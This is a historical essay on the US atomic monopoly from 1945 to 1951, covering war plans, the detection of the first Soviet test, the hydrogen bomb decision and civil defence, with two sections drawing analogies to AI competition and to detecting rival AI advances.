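Some of the chiefs were uneasy about this. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, persuaded the others to approve HALFMOON only "for planning purposes", because nobody could be sure that the president would allow the bomb to be used. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the navy, had attacked an earlier draft for giving up Western Europe without a struggle and so handing its workers and factories to the enemy. His objection was sound, though it also served the navy's interests, since the plans gave the leading role to the air force.

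In January 1949 the chiefs approved TROJAN, which added a detailed list of targets in 70 Soviet cities. It required 133 bombs, including eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad. That December the chiefs replaced it with OFFTACKLE, which required 292 bombs in the first three months. Even with that many bombs, the planners did not expect to land an army in Western Europe until about two years into the war.

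| Plan or estimate | Bombs wanted | Bombs in the stockpile (official count) |
|---|---|---|
| Norstad, September 1945 | 123 to 466 | 2 |
| First joint plan, 1946 | 196 | 9 |
| TROJAN, January 1949 | 133 | 50 in 1948, 170 in 1949 |
| OFFTACKLE, December 1949 | 292 | 170 in 1949, 299 in 1950 |

The chiefs judged that the existing stockpile and two months' production would cover TROJAN. TROJAN was the first of these plans for which the country had close to enough bombs, and it came only seven months before Joe-1. Norris (2013) contends in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the numbers of weapons the United States thought it needed during the Cold War were arbitrary. Norstad's arithmetic supports this claim, since his ideal total would have fallen from 466 to about 180 if he had allowed one bomb for each city instead of three.

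### The Harmon report

James Forrestal, the first secretary of defence, doubted that bombing alone could win a war. In October 1948 the air force assured him that its chief, General Hoyt Vandenberg, was "absolutely certain" that his crews could drop the bomb wherever they wanted. Forrestal then asked the joint chiefs to find out whether the bombers would get through and what the bombs would do if they did.

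A committee of six officers, two from each service, studied the second question, led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort Resulting from the Strategic Air Offensive*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) assumed that every bomb in TROJAN would reach its target area and that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. Under these generous assumptions, they estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure 4 million more, and temporarily cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent.

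The committee expected the bombs to wreck 70 to 95 per cent of the capacity to make high-grade aviation fuel and 35 to 50 per cent of raw steel production, but almost none of the country's electricity supply. Workers could soon repair the railways. Fuel shortages would eventually cripple the Soviet army and air force, though the committee could not say when, because it did not know how much fuel the Soviets had stored.

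Meanwhile, the Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East. Harmon and his colleagues did not expect the Soviet government to surrender, either. They thought the bombing would convince most of the population that their government had been right about foreigners, and make them fight harder. They still recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible as early as possible, because no other weapon could do such serious damage so fast. The chiefs agreed with most of this, but called the psychological findings informed opinion about something nobody could measure.

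The chiefs gave the first question to Vandenberg, whose service would fly the missions, and in December 1948 he told them that the attack would succeed. Denfeld replied that Vandenberg was relying on assumptions because so little was known about Soviet defences. The state of the Strategic Air Command, the part of the air force that would deliver the bombs, gave some support to Denfeld's doubts. Curtis LeMay took over the command in October 1948, and in January 1949 he ordered every crew to fly a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, at night and from high altitude. By his own account, not one aircraft completed the mission as planned.

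An independent group of analysts at the Pentagon answered the question in February 1950. Condit reports their estimate that 70 to 85 per cent of the aircraft carrying atomic bombs would drop them in the target area, provided that the air force corrected shortages of bases, fuel and transport aircraft. They expected each bomb to destroy between half and two-thirds of an industrial target. Together these figures imply that the attack would destroy about 35 to 57 per cent of what it aimed at. The analysts also expected to lose 30 per cent of the bombers in night attacks and 50 per cent in daytime attacks. The force was dangerous by early 1950, but it would have fallen well short of the perfect delivery Harmon's committee had assumed.

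### A number that Congress did not know

In January 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the Atomic Energy Act and the new chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, told an audience in Detroit that he did not know how many bombs the country had or how fast it was making them. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* quotes him asking whether the United States had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". It probably had a little over a hundred at the time.

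Congress was then deciding how to divide a tight budget between bombers, aircraft carriers and troops. Its members did not know how many bombs there were, so they could not tell whether the air force was asking for too many aircraft or too few. They also could not check a claim like Louis Johnson's that the American lead was big enough to be decisive.

Secrecy also confused the military. To judge what TROJAN would achieve, Harmon and colleagues used the best forecast available, an official estimate of how far and how fast the Soviet army would advance. The intelligence officers who wrote it noted that nobody had told them the timing, scale or likely effect of American atomic attacks, so they had left the attacks out, even though the atomic bomb was the main American weapon.

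The obvious argument for secrecy is that Stalin would have taken the bomb less seriously if he had known how few the United States had. This was a good reason in 1947, when it had 13 bombs, but a weaker one in 1949, when the true number might have impressed him. Moscow could also estimate the number, because Klaus Fuchs had told Soviet intelligence roughly how much bomb material the American plants were making each month. For a time, Stalin's advisers may have had a better idea of the stockpile than the chairman of the committee that oversaw it. McMahon himself had not decided whether the number should be published.

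### London and Berlin

James Byrnes first tried to use the bomb as diplomatic leverage in September 1945, at a meeting of foreign ministers in London. He had hoped to do so without mentioning it, but at a reception Molotov asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes joked that Southerners carried their artillery in their hip pockets and that he would use his if Molotov did not stop stalling. Molotov kept stalling, and a few days later he proposed a toast to the bomb. The conference ended on 2 October without an agreement.

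It is hard to blame the bomb alone for this, because the ministers also disagreed about substantive issues, such as who should govern Romania and Bulgaria. But Byrnes gained nothing from having the bomb. The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the American monopoly made Stalin more careful to avoid war but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look intimidated. The London meeting fits the claim about compromise well.

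The Berlin blockade is a better test of the first half. In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals to the Western sectors of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The Western powers supplied those sectors by air. In mid-July the United States also sent about sixty B-29s to bases in Britain. Journalists assumed the planes were atomic bombers, and Washington did not correct them.

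The aircraft carried no atomic bombs and could not have, because none had the altered bomb bay needed to hold them. The Atomic Energy Commission also still had custody of the bombs. On 21 July, a few days after the bombers arrived, Forrestal asked Truman to transfer the whole stockpile to the armed forces. According to Wellerstein, the air force secretary, Stuart Symington, compared the bomb to goods that salesmen take out on the road. Truman replied that it was no ordinary military weapon, because it was "used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". He ended the meeting by saying that this was "no time to be juggling an atom bomb around", and turned the request down two days later. That September, officers were still briefing him on plans to build stores for atomic bombs in Britain, which would save ten days in an emergency.

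Historians disagree about what the bombers achieved. Stalin never ordered his forces to shoot at the transport aircraft, and fear of an atomic war may have been one reason. But the American monopoly had not deterred him from starting the blockade, and he kept it up for ten months after the B-29s arrived. He gave way in May 1949, after the airlift had survived the winter and a Western counter-blockade had hurt East German industry. The airlift and counter-blockade are enough to explain his retreat, although nobody can rule out that the bombers helped. The lasting effect was on American strategy, because the air force was now in the British bases that HALFMOON had assumed it could use.

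### The case for striking first

Perhaps the United States should have made a serious threat, since a half-hearted one achieved so little. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb before long, after which two hostile powers would face each other with growing arsenals indefinitely. Under those conditions, even a 1 per cent chance of war each year would add up to about 40 per cent over fifty years. A war fought before the Soviets had the bomb would be one-sided, and if Stalin gave in to an ultimatum there would be no war at all. On this view, waiting only made the same war worse. Von Neumann is often credited with saying, about when to attack, "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?"

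Counting only lives, the early war is worth fighting if *A* < *p* × *r* × *B*. *A* is the number of people it would kill, *B* is the number a later war would kill, *p* is the chance of the later war if nobody acts, and *r* is the share of that chance the early war would remove. Suppose that *A* is the Harmon committee's figure of 2.7 million, that a later war with hydrogen bombs would kill 100 million, and that the early war would remove the danger completely. Then any chance of a later war above 2.7 per cent would justify attacking. Many sensible people in 1948 would have put the chance much higher.

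Two of these numbers are far too favourable to an early war. The 2.7 million deaths cover only the first month of bombing, and the committee did not expect the bombing to end the war. The Soviet army would have overrun most of Western Europe, and the Western allies would have had to fight their way back in. The war might also have failed to remove the danger, because it could have left most of the Soviet bomb project standing. The Harmon report said that too little was known about the Soviet atomic plants to assign any bombs to them, and that the attacks on the 70 cities were unlikely to destroy much of the programme by accident. To destroy the rest, the United States would have had to occupy the country, or at least the parts with uranium and reactors. An early war that killed 20 million people and removed half the danger would have been worth fighting only if the chance of a later war exceeded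 40 per cent.

The United States may also never have had enough bombs to attack the Soviet Union in time to stop its atomic programme. In 1946 and 1947, when Kurchatov was still building up the programme, it had nine and then thirteen bombs, and thirty aircraft to carry them, which was too few to defeat the Soviet Union. By the time it had enough bombs for TROJAN, Kurchatov's plutonium reactor had been running for seven months.

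An ultimatum was a better idea than a war because it could work even with a small stockpile, as long as Stalin believed the threat. But he had resisted pressure in London, and to prove that he had stopped work on a bomb, he would have had to accept the kind of foreign inspection he had refused in the talks over the Baruch plan. If he had refused again, Truman would have had to start the war or show that he was bluffing.

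Truman was poorly suited to either course. In 1948 he told the atomic energy commissioners that he had ordered the bomb's use once and did not want to "have to do that again, ever". That September he assured military leaders that he would use it if he had to, but in November he approved NSC 20/4, a policy statement under which the United States would pursue its aims by "methods short of war" and would not attack first. Many Americans would have objected to a surprise attack on moral grounds, and Army Secretary Kenneth Royall had already noticed that some people in government questioned any use of the bomb on those grounds.

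Air force commanders were less patient. In a letter to Vandenberg, General George Kenney, LeMay's predecessor, proposed rethinking the national attitude to what he said people wrongly called preventive war. It would not be preventive, he wrote, "because we are already at war". LeMay was careful to say that he did not mean attacking Russia tomorrow. He compared the choice to facing a man with a baseball bat, whom one can hit as he starts to swing. That is pre-emption, striking an enemy who is about to attack. It is much easier to justify than preventive war, and LeMay's comparison did not justify attacking a country that did not yet have the bomb.

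The means available before 1949 could not have done what Russell and von Neumann wanted. That is a better reason for rejecting preventive war than the one sometimes given, that the later war never came. The absence of that war so far means that millions of people lived who would have died in an early one, but it doesn't show that the risk was low, since a country can take a large gamble and win.

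### What the monopoly did buy

The other answer to the critics is that the United States did use its monopoly, though less dramatically. The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947, while the Soviet army remained the largest in Europe. Truman held the military budget for the year beginning July 1949 to about $14.4 billion. Americans felt able to bring their soldiers home and help pay for rebuilding Western Europe partly because they believed the bomb would deter Stalin from marching to the Channel. Under the same protection, five Western European countries signed a defence treaty in March 1948, and the United States joined them and others in the North Atlantic Treaty a year later.

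The alternative would have been expensive. In 1948 the chiefs drew up a plan to expand the army from 20 divisions to 80 in the first two years of a war. The Munitions Board, which checked whether industry could support such plans, found that the country would be 4.2 million people short by the end of the second year. Keeping even a fraction of that force in peacetime would have required more conscription and higher taxes than Congress wanted to impose.

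This argument depends on Stalin having been tempted to invade, and the evidence for that is thin. The CIA's analysts, who were badly wrong about the Soviet bomb, concluded at the time that he was not about to attack the West. If they were right, he would not have invaded even without the American monopoly. The monopoly could still have been useful for reassuring Europeans, who would have been slower to invest and quicker to make terms with Moscow if they feared an invasion. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, told Washington in early 1948 that a Western European alliance could not be effective without assurance of American support, at a time when the United States had few troops to offer.

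Relying on the bomb left the United States promising to defend Western Europe while planning to evacuate it, as Denfeld had pointed out. Condit writes that the budget cuts had reduced conventional forces so far that they "effectively dictated a nuclear strategy". This saved money during the monopoly, but the country would have to pay for the missing forces once the Soviet Union also had the bomb. So the monopoly probably did allow a few years of reconstruction at low cost. Those years would have been a good time to prepare for the monopoly's end, but the cost was low only because the United States was not preparing.

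### Would an AI lead tempt anyone to strike first?

The argument about striking first has returned in discussions of AI, in a version where both sides have a motive to strike. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) starts from the fact that the leading AI powers have nuclear-armed rivals. A country cannot safely attack such a rival unless it can destroy nearly all of the rival's missiles, submarines and mobile launchers at once and shoot down the few missiles that remain. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that cost has made this impossible so far. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the rival can always afford to build more missiles than the attacker can stop.

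He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by 90%. A country well ahead in AI could then build interceptors for less than its rival's missiles cost. It could also afford fleets of radar satellites to find submarines by their wakes, and underwater drones to follow them. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, so a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That would also weaken the moral objection to striking first.

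Pimpale's figures don't quite support a tenfold saving. In the accounts of the two rocket companies he uses as a guide, research, development and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending, and the rest goes on producing and launching rockets. If AI did all the research, development and administration for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of production and launch costs. Pimpale argues that much of this spending is also for office work, such as engineering and testing. He may be right, but the tenfold claim depends heavily on it.

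Time is a larger difficulty. After Hiroshima, the United States needed almost three and a half years to collect enough bombs for its first workable war plan, even though it already had a proven design. Copying software is much faster than making plutonium, but a country would still have to build tens of thousands of satellites, drones and interceptors. The six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 would run out long before anyone had finished building them. The leader would need a much longer lead, or AI that could speed up factories as well as research.

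The follower has a different problem, which may be more dangerous. Stalin could not attack the plants at Hanford or Oak Ridge, so he had to race. A country that falls behind in AI today could poison its rival's training data, sabotage its chip supply or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Pimpale points out that such measures would work only if the follower took them before the leader had trained the systems that mattered. That early, it would be hard to know how large the lead was or whether it would last. In 1949, American analysts were wrong by almost four years about when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, though they had studied the country since the war. A government that made a similar mistake about AI could start a war to prevent a first strike that its rival could not carry out for years.

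## Detecting the first Soviet test and responding to it

American forecasts of the first Soviet test were off by nearly four years, but the United States learned of the test within days. Its detection system had been running routinely for only four or five months.

### A detector with nothing to detect

In September 1946 General Vandenberg, who then ran the CIA's predecessor, asked Groves what instruments could detect a foreign test. *The Detection of Joe 1* (Northrup and Rock, 1966) reports that Groves replied only at the end of December, saying the job was feasible but needed new instruments and procedures. (Northrup was technical director of the air force office that eventually did the work.) In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a banker who had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, asked who was checking the upper atmosphere for radioactivity from foreign tests. Nobody was, though Forrestal's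 reaction, quoted in Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, was "Hell! We must be doing it!" Strauss told him that if the armed services would not take the job, the Commission would, and its request for money would show Congress that nobody had been watching.

In June the intelligence staff estimated that a system would take two years to set up. Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, called that unacceptable, but the estimate proved about right. On 16 September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, the army chief of staff, told the army air forces to detect atomic explosions anywhere in the world. The air forces became a separate service two days later. Northrup and Rock point out that Eisenhower's order came with no money and no priority.

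The three ways to detect a distant explosion were to measure the shaking of the ground, listen for the sound, and collect the radioactive debris. Oppenheimer thought only the seismic method had much promise. He expected an explosion high in the air to turn the bomb into particles too small and scattered to collect, and in March 1948 he called the debris programme "nonsense". Frederick Henriques, the chief scientist of Tracerlab, a small Boston company that made radiation instruments, calculated that the vaporised bomb would condense into larger particles as it cooled. The Sandstone tests that spring proved him right. Aircraft thousands of miles away collected usable debris, including tiny metal spheres, while the seismic and acoustic instruments did badly.

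The air force office was constantly short of money. It asked for $30 million for research in its first year, but a Pentagon committee chaired by Oppenheimer approved only part of the programme. The budget fell to $12 million and then to $6 million. By the spring of 1949 the office nevertheless had an interim network of about 1,300 people, with weather planes flying regularly from Alaska to the North Pole and to Japan. Each plane carried paper filters to catch dust.

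The navy had a cheaper method, which was to collect rainwater. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford recall in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* that in early 1948 a radiation detector on their laboratory roof gave higher readings whenever it rained. Rain washes particles out of the air, and a chemical that waterworks use to settle silt would concentrate them. By April 1949 the navy had metal roofs draining into tanks in Washington and on Kodiak Island, Alaska. Its scientists had asked for $80,000 to build a network, while the air force wanted $32 million to fly filters.

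Strauss's case for the detection system did not depend on when the Soviets would have a bomb. The official forecast gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date. If the air force had worked to that forecast, it could have taken another year to get the system ready and missed the test.

### Alert 112

On Saturday 3 September 1949, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska exposed a filter paper for three hours at 18,000 feet east of the Kamchatka peninsula. Technicians measured 85 radioactive counts a minute on the paper. The threshold for an alert was 50, but it had been 100 until 1 August, so the same reading would not have triggered an alert a few weeks earlier. A second paper from the same plane gave 153, which was above both thresholds. This was the system's 112th alert, and all the earlier ones had natural causes. At the data centre in Washington, a chart from Friday's briefing still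 showed 1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

The air force sent more planes. Over the next two weeks, 92 special flights collected more than 500 radioactive samples between Guam, the North Pole and the British Isles. Early on Wednesday 7 September, chemists found that the first samples contained isotopes that only fission could have produced, but these could still have come from a reactor accident.

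Dating the debris could show whether it came from a bomb or a reactor. Fission makes many radioactive isotopes, each with a known decay rate. Barium-140 loses half its atoms in about 13 days and zirconium-95 in about 64, so the ratio of barium to zirconium halves roughly every 16 days. If *R*₀ is the ratio at the moment of fission and *R* is the ratio in the sample, the age in days is about 16 × log₂(*R*₀/*R*). Tracerlab worked out these "radioactive birthdays" for several isotopes, and they agreed. That pointed to a bomb, which makes all its isotopes at once. A reactor makes them over weeks or months, so their apparent ages would disagree.

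By the evening of Friday 9 September the radioactive air had crossed North America and was heading over the Atlantic. The Americans wanted British samples, but asking for them might break the Atomic Energy Act. Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, telephoned the British representative anyway because he had no time to find out whether it was legal, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history. British aircraft then found more debris north of Scotland. Their next routine flight was not due until 14 September, and Burr thinks that without the American warning they could have missed important evidence.

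The detection programme almost lost its funding while this was happening. On 12 September a panel set up months earlier to review it recommended cuts, and by 16 September the Pentagon's research board had ordered the programme to stop spending. Officials had to persuade the board's chairman to reverse the order.

On 19 September four experts led by Vannevar Bush reviewed the evidence. One of them, Oppenheimer, drafted the conclusion that the debris was consistent with an atomic bomb. Tracerlab dated the explosion to midnight Greenwich time at the start of 29 August, an hour before it actually happened. Other estimates were less precise. The navy thought the explosion had probably happened no earlier than 24 August. The debris also showed that the bomb used plutonium inside a uranium shell, much like the Nagasaki bomb, and the navy's chemists used rainwater from Kodiak to confirm the plutonium.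 Analysts later rechecked the acoustic records and found weak signals at two stations, which they used to place the test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and to estimate its yield at about 20 kilotons.

The Soviet bomb's similarity to the Nagasaki bomb was a possible sign of spying. At the congressional hearing on 17 October, Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviets could have found the best method without outside help. Hillenkoetter credited Soviet science. British police arrested Fuchs a few months later.

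### Truman's announcement

Truman was slow to accept and announce the finding. Louis Johnson, his defence secretary, had sided with the few experts who still doubted the evidence. On 20 September Truman told Lilienthal that he was not certain the Soviets had the bomb and wanted to wait. Britain had just devalued the pound, the United States faced possible strikes, and the United Nations General Assembly was meeting. Lilienthal and his colleagues replied that about 300 people already knew and that someone would talk.

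Truman announced the test on 23 September. According to Northrup and Rock, officials were discussing a delay of a few days that morning when a caller warned that a rumour was about to reach the newspapers. Hewlett and Duncan report that Truman had told Senator McMahon on 22 September that he would announce the test, so the call probably mattered less than Northrup and Rock's account suggests. Truman's statement referred to an atomic "explosion" rather than a bomb, perhaps because he still had doubts.

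Stalin's government had kept the test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up their own programme, and it did not know that the Americans could detect a test. It did not test again until September 1951, so without the filters and the rain tanks, Washington might have spent another two years expecting the first Soviet bomb in 1953.

### What was ready and what was rushed

The United States had already planned to make more bombs. In a July 1949 letter, *President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)*, Truman wrote that the military would soon propose a large expansion. New plants would cost at least $300 million to build, and running costs would rise by about $60 million a year. He asked Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal to judge whether the expansion was necessary. By 14 September they had a draft report in favour, but only the Defense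 Department had reached that conclusion. The State Department and the Commission had not seen the evidence for it. Lilienthal disliked this but let the report go forward in October.

On 20 October Truman said that he would ask Congress for the money early the next year and that the Soviet bomb had not influenced him (Levin Chronicle, *U.S. Move To Expand Atomic Energy Facilities*, 1949). This was a fair account of the plan's origin, but he had a reason to play down the connection, since he had decided against an immediate request partly to avoid making the government look alarmed. He approved a much larger expansion, $1.4 billion for new plants, on 9 October 1950, after the Korean War had begun (Department of Energy, *Timeline of Events*).

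The hydrogen bomb decision was more hurried. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse heavy forms of hydrogen, and can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. A small group at Los Alamos had been studying the idea for years, and a related experiment was under discussion for the 1951 tests. But nobody knew how to start the reaction, and the most important calculations required a computer that was still unfinished.

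A week after the announcement, Strauss drafted a memorandum to his fellow commissioners arguing that the United States had lost its absolute superiority and could regain it only by a "quantum jump" to the hydrogen bomb. Early in October the secretary of the National Security Council raised the subject with Truman, who seemed to know nothing about it but wanted a proposal quickly. The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez flew to Washington to lobby for the bomb. Oppenheimer doubted that an aircraft could ever carry such a weapon, and complained that Congress and the military had seized on it as "the answer to the problem posed by the Russian advance".

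On 30 October the General Advisory Committee (1949), the Commission's scientific advisers under Oppenheimer, opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They were also dissatisfied with the current scale of bomb-material production, so they did not oppose arming in general. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners told Truman that he needed to decide soon because Congress's atomic energy committee was about to act. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), issued on 31 January, Truman said only that the Commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

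Truman had taken less than four months to commit the country to a weapon that nobody yet knew how to design. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable method early in 1951, and the first full test, in 1952, was nearly a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Supporters of the decision were right that the Soviets would try to build one too. The Soviets tested a much weaker device with some hydrogen fuel in August 1953, and a bomb using the same method as the Americans in November 1955. The jump that Strauss wanted gave the United States a lead of about three years, shorter than the first monopoly.

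Truman ordered a review of American strategy on the day of his hydrogen bomb statement. The directive, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, asked the secretaries of state and defence to reconsider the country's aims in light of the Soviet Union's "probable fission bomb capability and possible thermonuclear bomb capability". Their report, dated 14 April 1950, called for a huge increase in military spending, but Truman did not act on it until after North Korea invaded the South in June.

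The review should have come before Truman announced his decision on the hydrogen bomb, because it might have helped him decide whether he needed one. He could also have asked earlier how to respond to a Soviet test, since the CIA had told him in July 1948 that one might come by mid-1950. The production plan was the best prepared of the main responses, but it too rested on military requirements that nobody outside the Pentagon had been able to check.

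### From one bomb to a usable force

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its only atomic bomb, which left it with none. It still needed more plutonium, a design that factories could produce repeatedly, and aircraft that could reach their targets. Washington had expected the first Soviet bomb to come later, and it now overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would build more.

In October the air force reported that the Soviets could already drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States and fly home, or reach targets further east on one-way missions. The CIA's April 1950 *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* predicted the size of the Soviet stockpile year by year.

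| Date | Bombs predicted by the CIA | What is known of the actual force |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1950 | 10 to 20 | Only one test so far |
| Mid-1951 | 25 to 45 | A handful of deliverable bombs by the end of the year |
| Mid-1952 | 45 to 90 | Production in quantity had not begun |
| Mid-1953 | 70 to 135 | Production in quantity began during the year |

The CIA suggested planning for 120 to 200 Soviet bombs by mid-1954. Before the test, it had expected at most 50 in 1955. The columns are not exactly comparable, since a stockpile can include bombs that no aircraft is ready to carry, but the gap in 1951 is too wide for that to explain easily. The debris could not have corrected the estimate, because it revealed the bomb's design and date but not how much plutonium the Soviets were making.

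The armed services thought 200 bombs reaching their targets would cause more than 10 million casualties and might knock the United States out of a war. The CIA repeated these figures, but warned that nobody had made a realistic estimate of how many bombs would get through. The State Department, army, navy and air force all dissented from the CIA's paper and disagreed with one another.

The United States had more than two years after Joe-1 before it faced even a handful of usable Soviet bombs. It had about four years, roughly as long as the monopoly had lasted, before it faced a growing arsenal. The danger to American cities came later still, if Ruane is right about the range of Soviet bombers. Congress used some of this time to pass a civil defence law in January 1951, but officials did not know how long they had.

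The political effects came much sooner. Burr writes that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support the North Korean invasion, which began ten months after the test. The Communist victory in China probably encouraged him as well, so it is hard to measure how much the bomb contributed. But a government can become more confident before it has a usable arsenal, so its rivals may have only months to prepare for bolder diplomacy even if they have years to prepare for an attack.

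### Is there an equivalent signal for AI?

An essay from the Modern War Institute, part of the US military academy at West Point, argues that AI is unlikely to have an equivalent of the paper filters. If a country built an AI far more capable than people, or one that could keep improving itself, its rivals might not be able to tell when it had done so, and the country itself might take time to realise. The 1949 Soviet test was at least a definite event, and senior officials still doubted the evidence for it.

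AI training does need physical things that outsiders can look for, such as chips, electricity and large buildings. Satellite pictures and purchase records could show how big a rival's programme was, but not how far it had got. In that respect they are more like the Bitterfeld calcium than the fallout. From outside, a data centre serving customers may look the same as one training a much better model. The link between size and ability also keeps changing. If Scher and colleagues are right that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a rival could reach the same ability with a ninth of the computing after two years.

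Released models are better evidence, because anyone with access can test them. The Modern War Institute essay cites the shock over the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and capable models as a sign that a rival's progress is hard to judge. But Americans learned about those models because DeepSeek released them. A public model shows only the minimum its developer can do, and a government that wanted to hide an advance, as Stalin did, would keep its best model private. Its researchers might then stop publishing, which would be a clue, as the silence of American physicists was for Flyorov. An unusually skilful cyberattack might be another clue, but it would come late, and investigators would have to rule out good hackers using an old AI.

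The air force got its detector working by practising on American explosions. AI developers could try something similar by recording what outsiders could have seen when their own models improved sharply, such as changes in chip orders, hiring, publications or electricity use. Intelligence agencies could then look for the same pattern abroad. They would have to decide beforehand which abilities mattered, and accept many false alarms. In 1949 checking a false alarm usually took some laboratory work and a few extra flights. An alarm about AI would be much harder to check, so a government might have to decide how to respond before it knew whether the alarm was real.

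## Preparing the population: civil defence from 1945 to 1951

On 30 June 1945, sixteen days before the Trinity test, Truman abolished the Office of Civilian Defense, which had trained volunteers to protect American towns from air raids that never came. He did not replace it. *U.S. Civil Defense Before 1950* (Jordan, 1966) traces what followed through government archives and newspapers. Over the next three and a half years, the government received four substantial studies of civil defence, meaning the warning, shelter, evacuation and rescue that protect civilians from attack. The United States still had no working civil defence service when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

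### The early studies

In June 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, whose staff of more than a thousand had studied bomb damage in Germany and Japan, reported on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It recommended building shelters, planning the evacuation of cities, setting up mobile fire and rescue units, and moving industry out of crowded centres. It wanted work to start immediately because the cost would otherwise become "prohibitive".

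The army's provost marshal general, who headed its military police, had finished a confidential study that April. His staff admired the British, who had announced an air-raid department in July 1935 and so had four years to recruit, train and correct mistakes before the war. The staff wanted the military to run a professional American service and to call for masses of volunteers only in an emergency.

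Another army board, under Major General Harold Bull, heard 59 witnesses and came to a different view about who should run civil defence. Soldiers would be busy fighting, so Bull wanted civilians in charge, though from inside the planned Department of Defense. He expected attacks on many cities at once, and thought each city would have to look after itself until mobile reserves arrived.

Sources disagree about the date of Bull's report. *Managing Armageddon* (Funigiello, 1990) gives 15 February 1948, but Jordan shows that the board submitted it on 28 February 1947 and that it stayed confidential until the following January. Jordan gives the publication date as 14 February 1948 in one place and 15 February in another. Officials probably released it on Saturday the 14th, in time for the Sunday newspapers. Bull therefore gave his advice with two and a half years of the monopoly left, and the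 public learned of it a year later.

Bull had advised the military to go on planning only if the president or Congress told it to. No such order came, but on 27 March 1948 Forrestal, as secretary of defence, set up an Office of Civil Defense Planning under Russell Hopley, president of the Northwestern Bell Telephone Company.

### The Hopley report

Hopley's staff at the Office of Civil Defense Planning published their plan that November. The 301-page *Civil Defense for National Security*, usually called the Hopley report, describes a complete organisation, down to the duties of individual posts in a town.

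The planners estimated that one atomic bomb on a large city could cause 100,000 casualties, 40,000 of whom would die at once or within a few weeks. When the air force gave warning of a raid, a local director would take charge from a control centre. After the explosion, crews with radiation meters would go in first and mark the areas too contaminated to enter. Firemen, police, doctors and rescue squads would follow. Wardens, each looking after a block or district, would give first aid and collect information for the other teams. If the city could not cope, its neighbours would send help under agreements made in advance, and the state would send mobile reserve battalions.

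In wartime this would take about 15 million people, or roughly one American in ten. Nearly all would be volunteers, and half a million would need training as leaders. A federal director with four deputies and a small staff would set policy, preferably reporting to the secretary of defence. Governors and local officials would run operations, although the federal office would direct them in a national emergency.

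The Office of Civil Defense Planning expected states, cities and factories to buy most of their own equipment. The federal government would supply part of the equipment for the best mobile battalions and specialised items such as radiation detectors, in amounts that depended on how much Congress chose to spend. Bomb shelters, potentially the largest expense, were among the subjects the planners thought needed more research.

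Jordan admires the plan but finds a serious gap in it. Hopley's staff described the finished organisation without explaining how to build it. They also gave the federal office the job of leading the states, but did not say what it could do if a state refused to follow.

### What Truman accepted and what he refused

Forrestal sent the report to the cabinet on 9 November 1948 and published it four days later, before anyone had time to study it. Hopley's staff had already posted several hundred copies to states, cities and patriotic organisations. Officials in the civilian departments came to suspect that the military was trying to gain control over civilian life in wartime. Jordan found no explicit record of this suspicion, and infers it from other papers and from what the officials did. Funigiello supports him, writing that the proposal to put the office under the secretary of defence immediately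 raised questions about martial law and civil liberties. The army, at least, did not want to run civil defence, partly because it expected to have to pay for it out of its own budget.

In a memorandum dated 3 March and released the next day, Truman (1949) accepted that the country needed to plan for civil defence and gave the work to the National Security Resources Board. He refused to create a permanent office because he thought the need was for planning and preparation "rather than operation of a full-scale civil defense program". This distinction was sensible as long as the Board did the planning.

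The Board was in no condition to do it. It was an advisory body created only in 1947, with a chairman and seven cabinet secretaries as members. The first chairman, Arthur Hill, disagreed with Truman's decision to limit it to advice and resigned in December 1948. The Senate rejected the next nominee, so John Steelman, one of Truman's aides, filled in for sixteen months. In June 1949 the Board handed responsibility for wartime disaster relief, which was most of civil defence, to the Federal Works Agency. Four weeks later the government merged that agency into a new one. By September the Board had eight people working on civil defence.

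The Defense Department did better with its own share of the work, recruiting civilians to watch for enemy aircraft. During Operation Lookout, an exercise held from 10 to 16 September 1949, 11,530 volunteers manned 539 observation posts in ten north-eastern states. That was a little under half the number planned, but the military thought it good for peacetime. The volunteers did not know that American scientists were analysing debris from Joe-1 that same week.

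### The public loses patience

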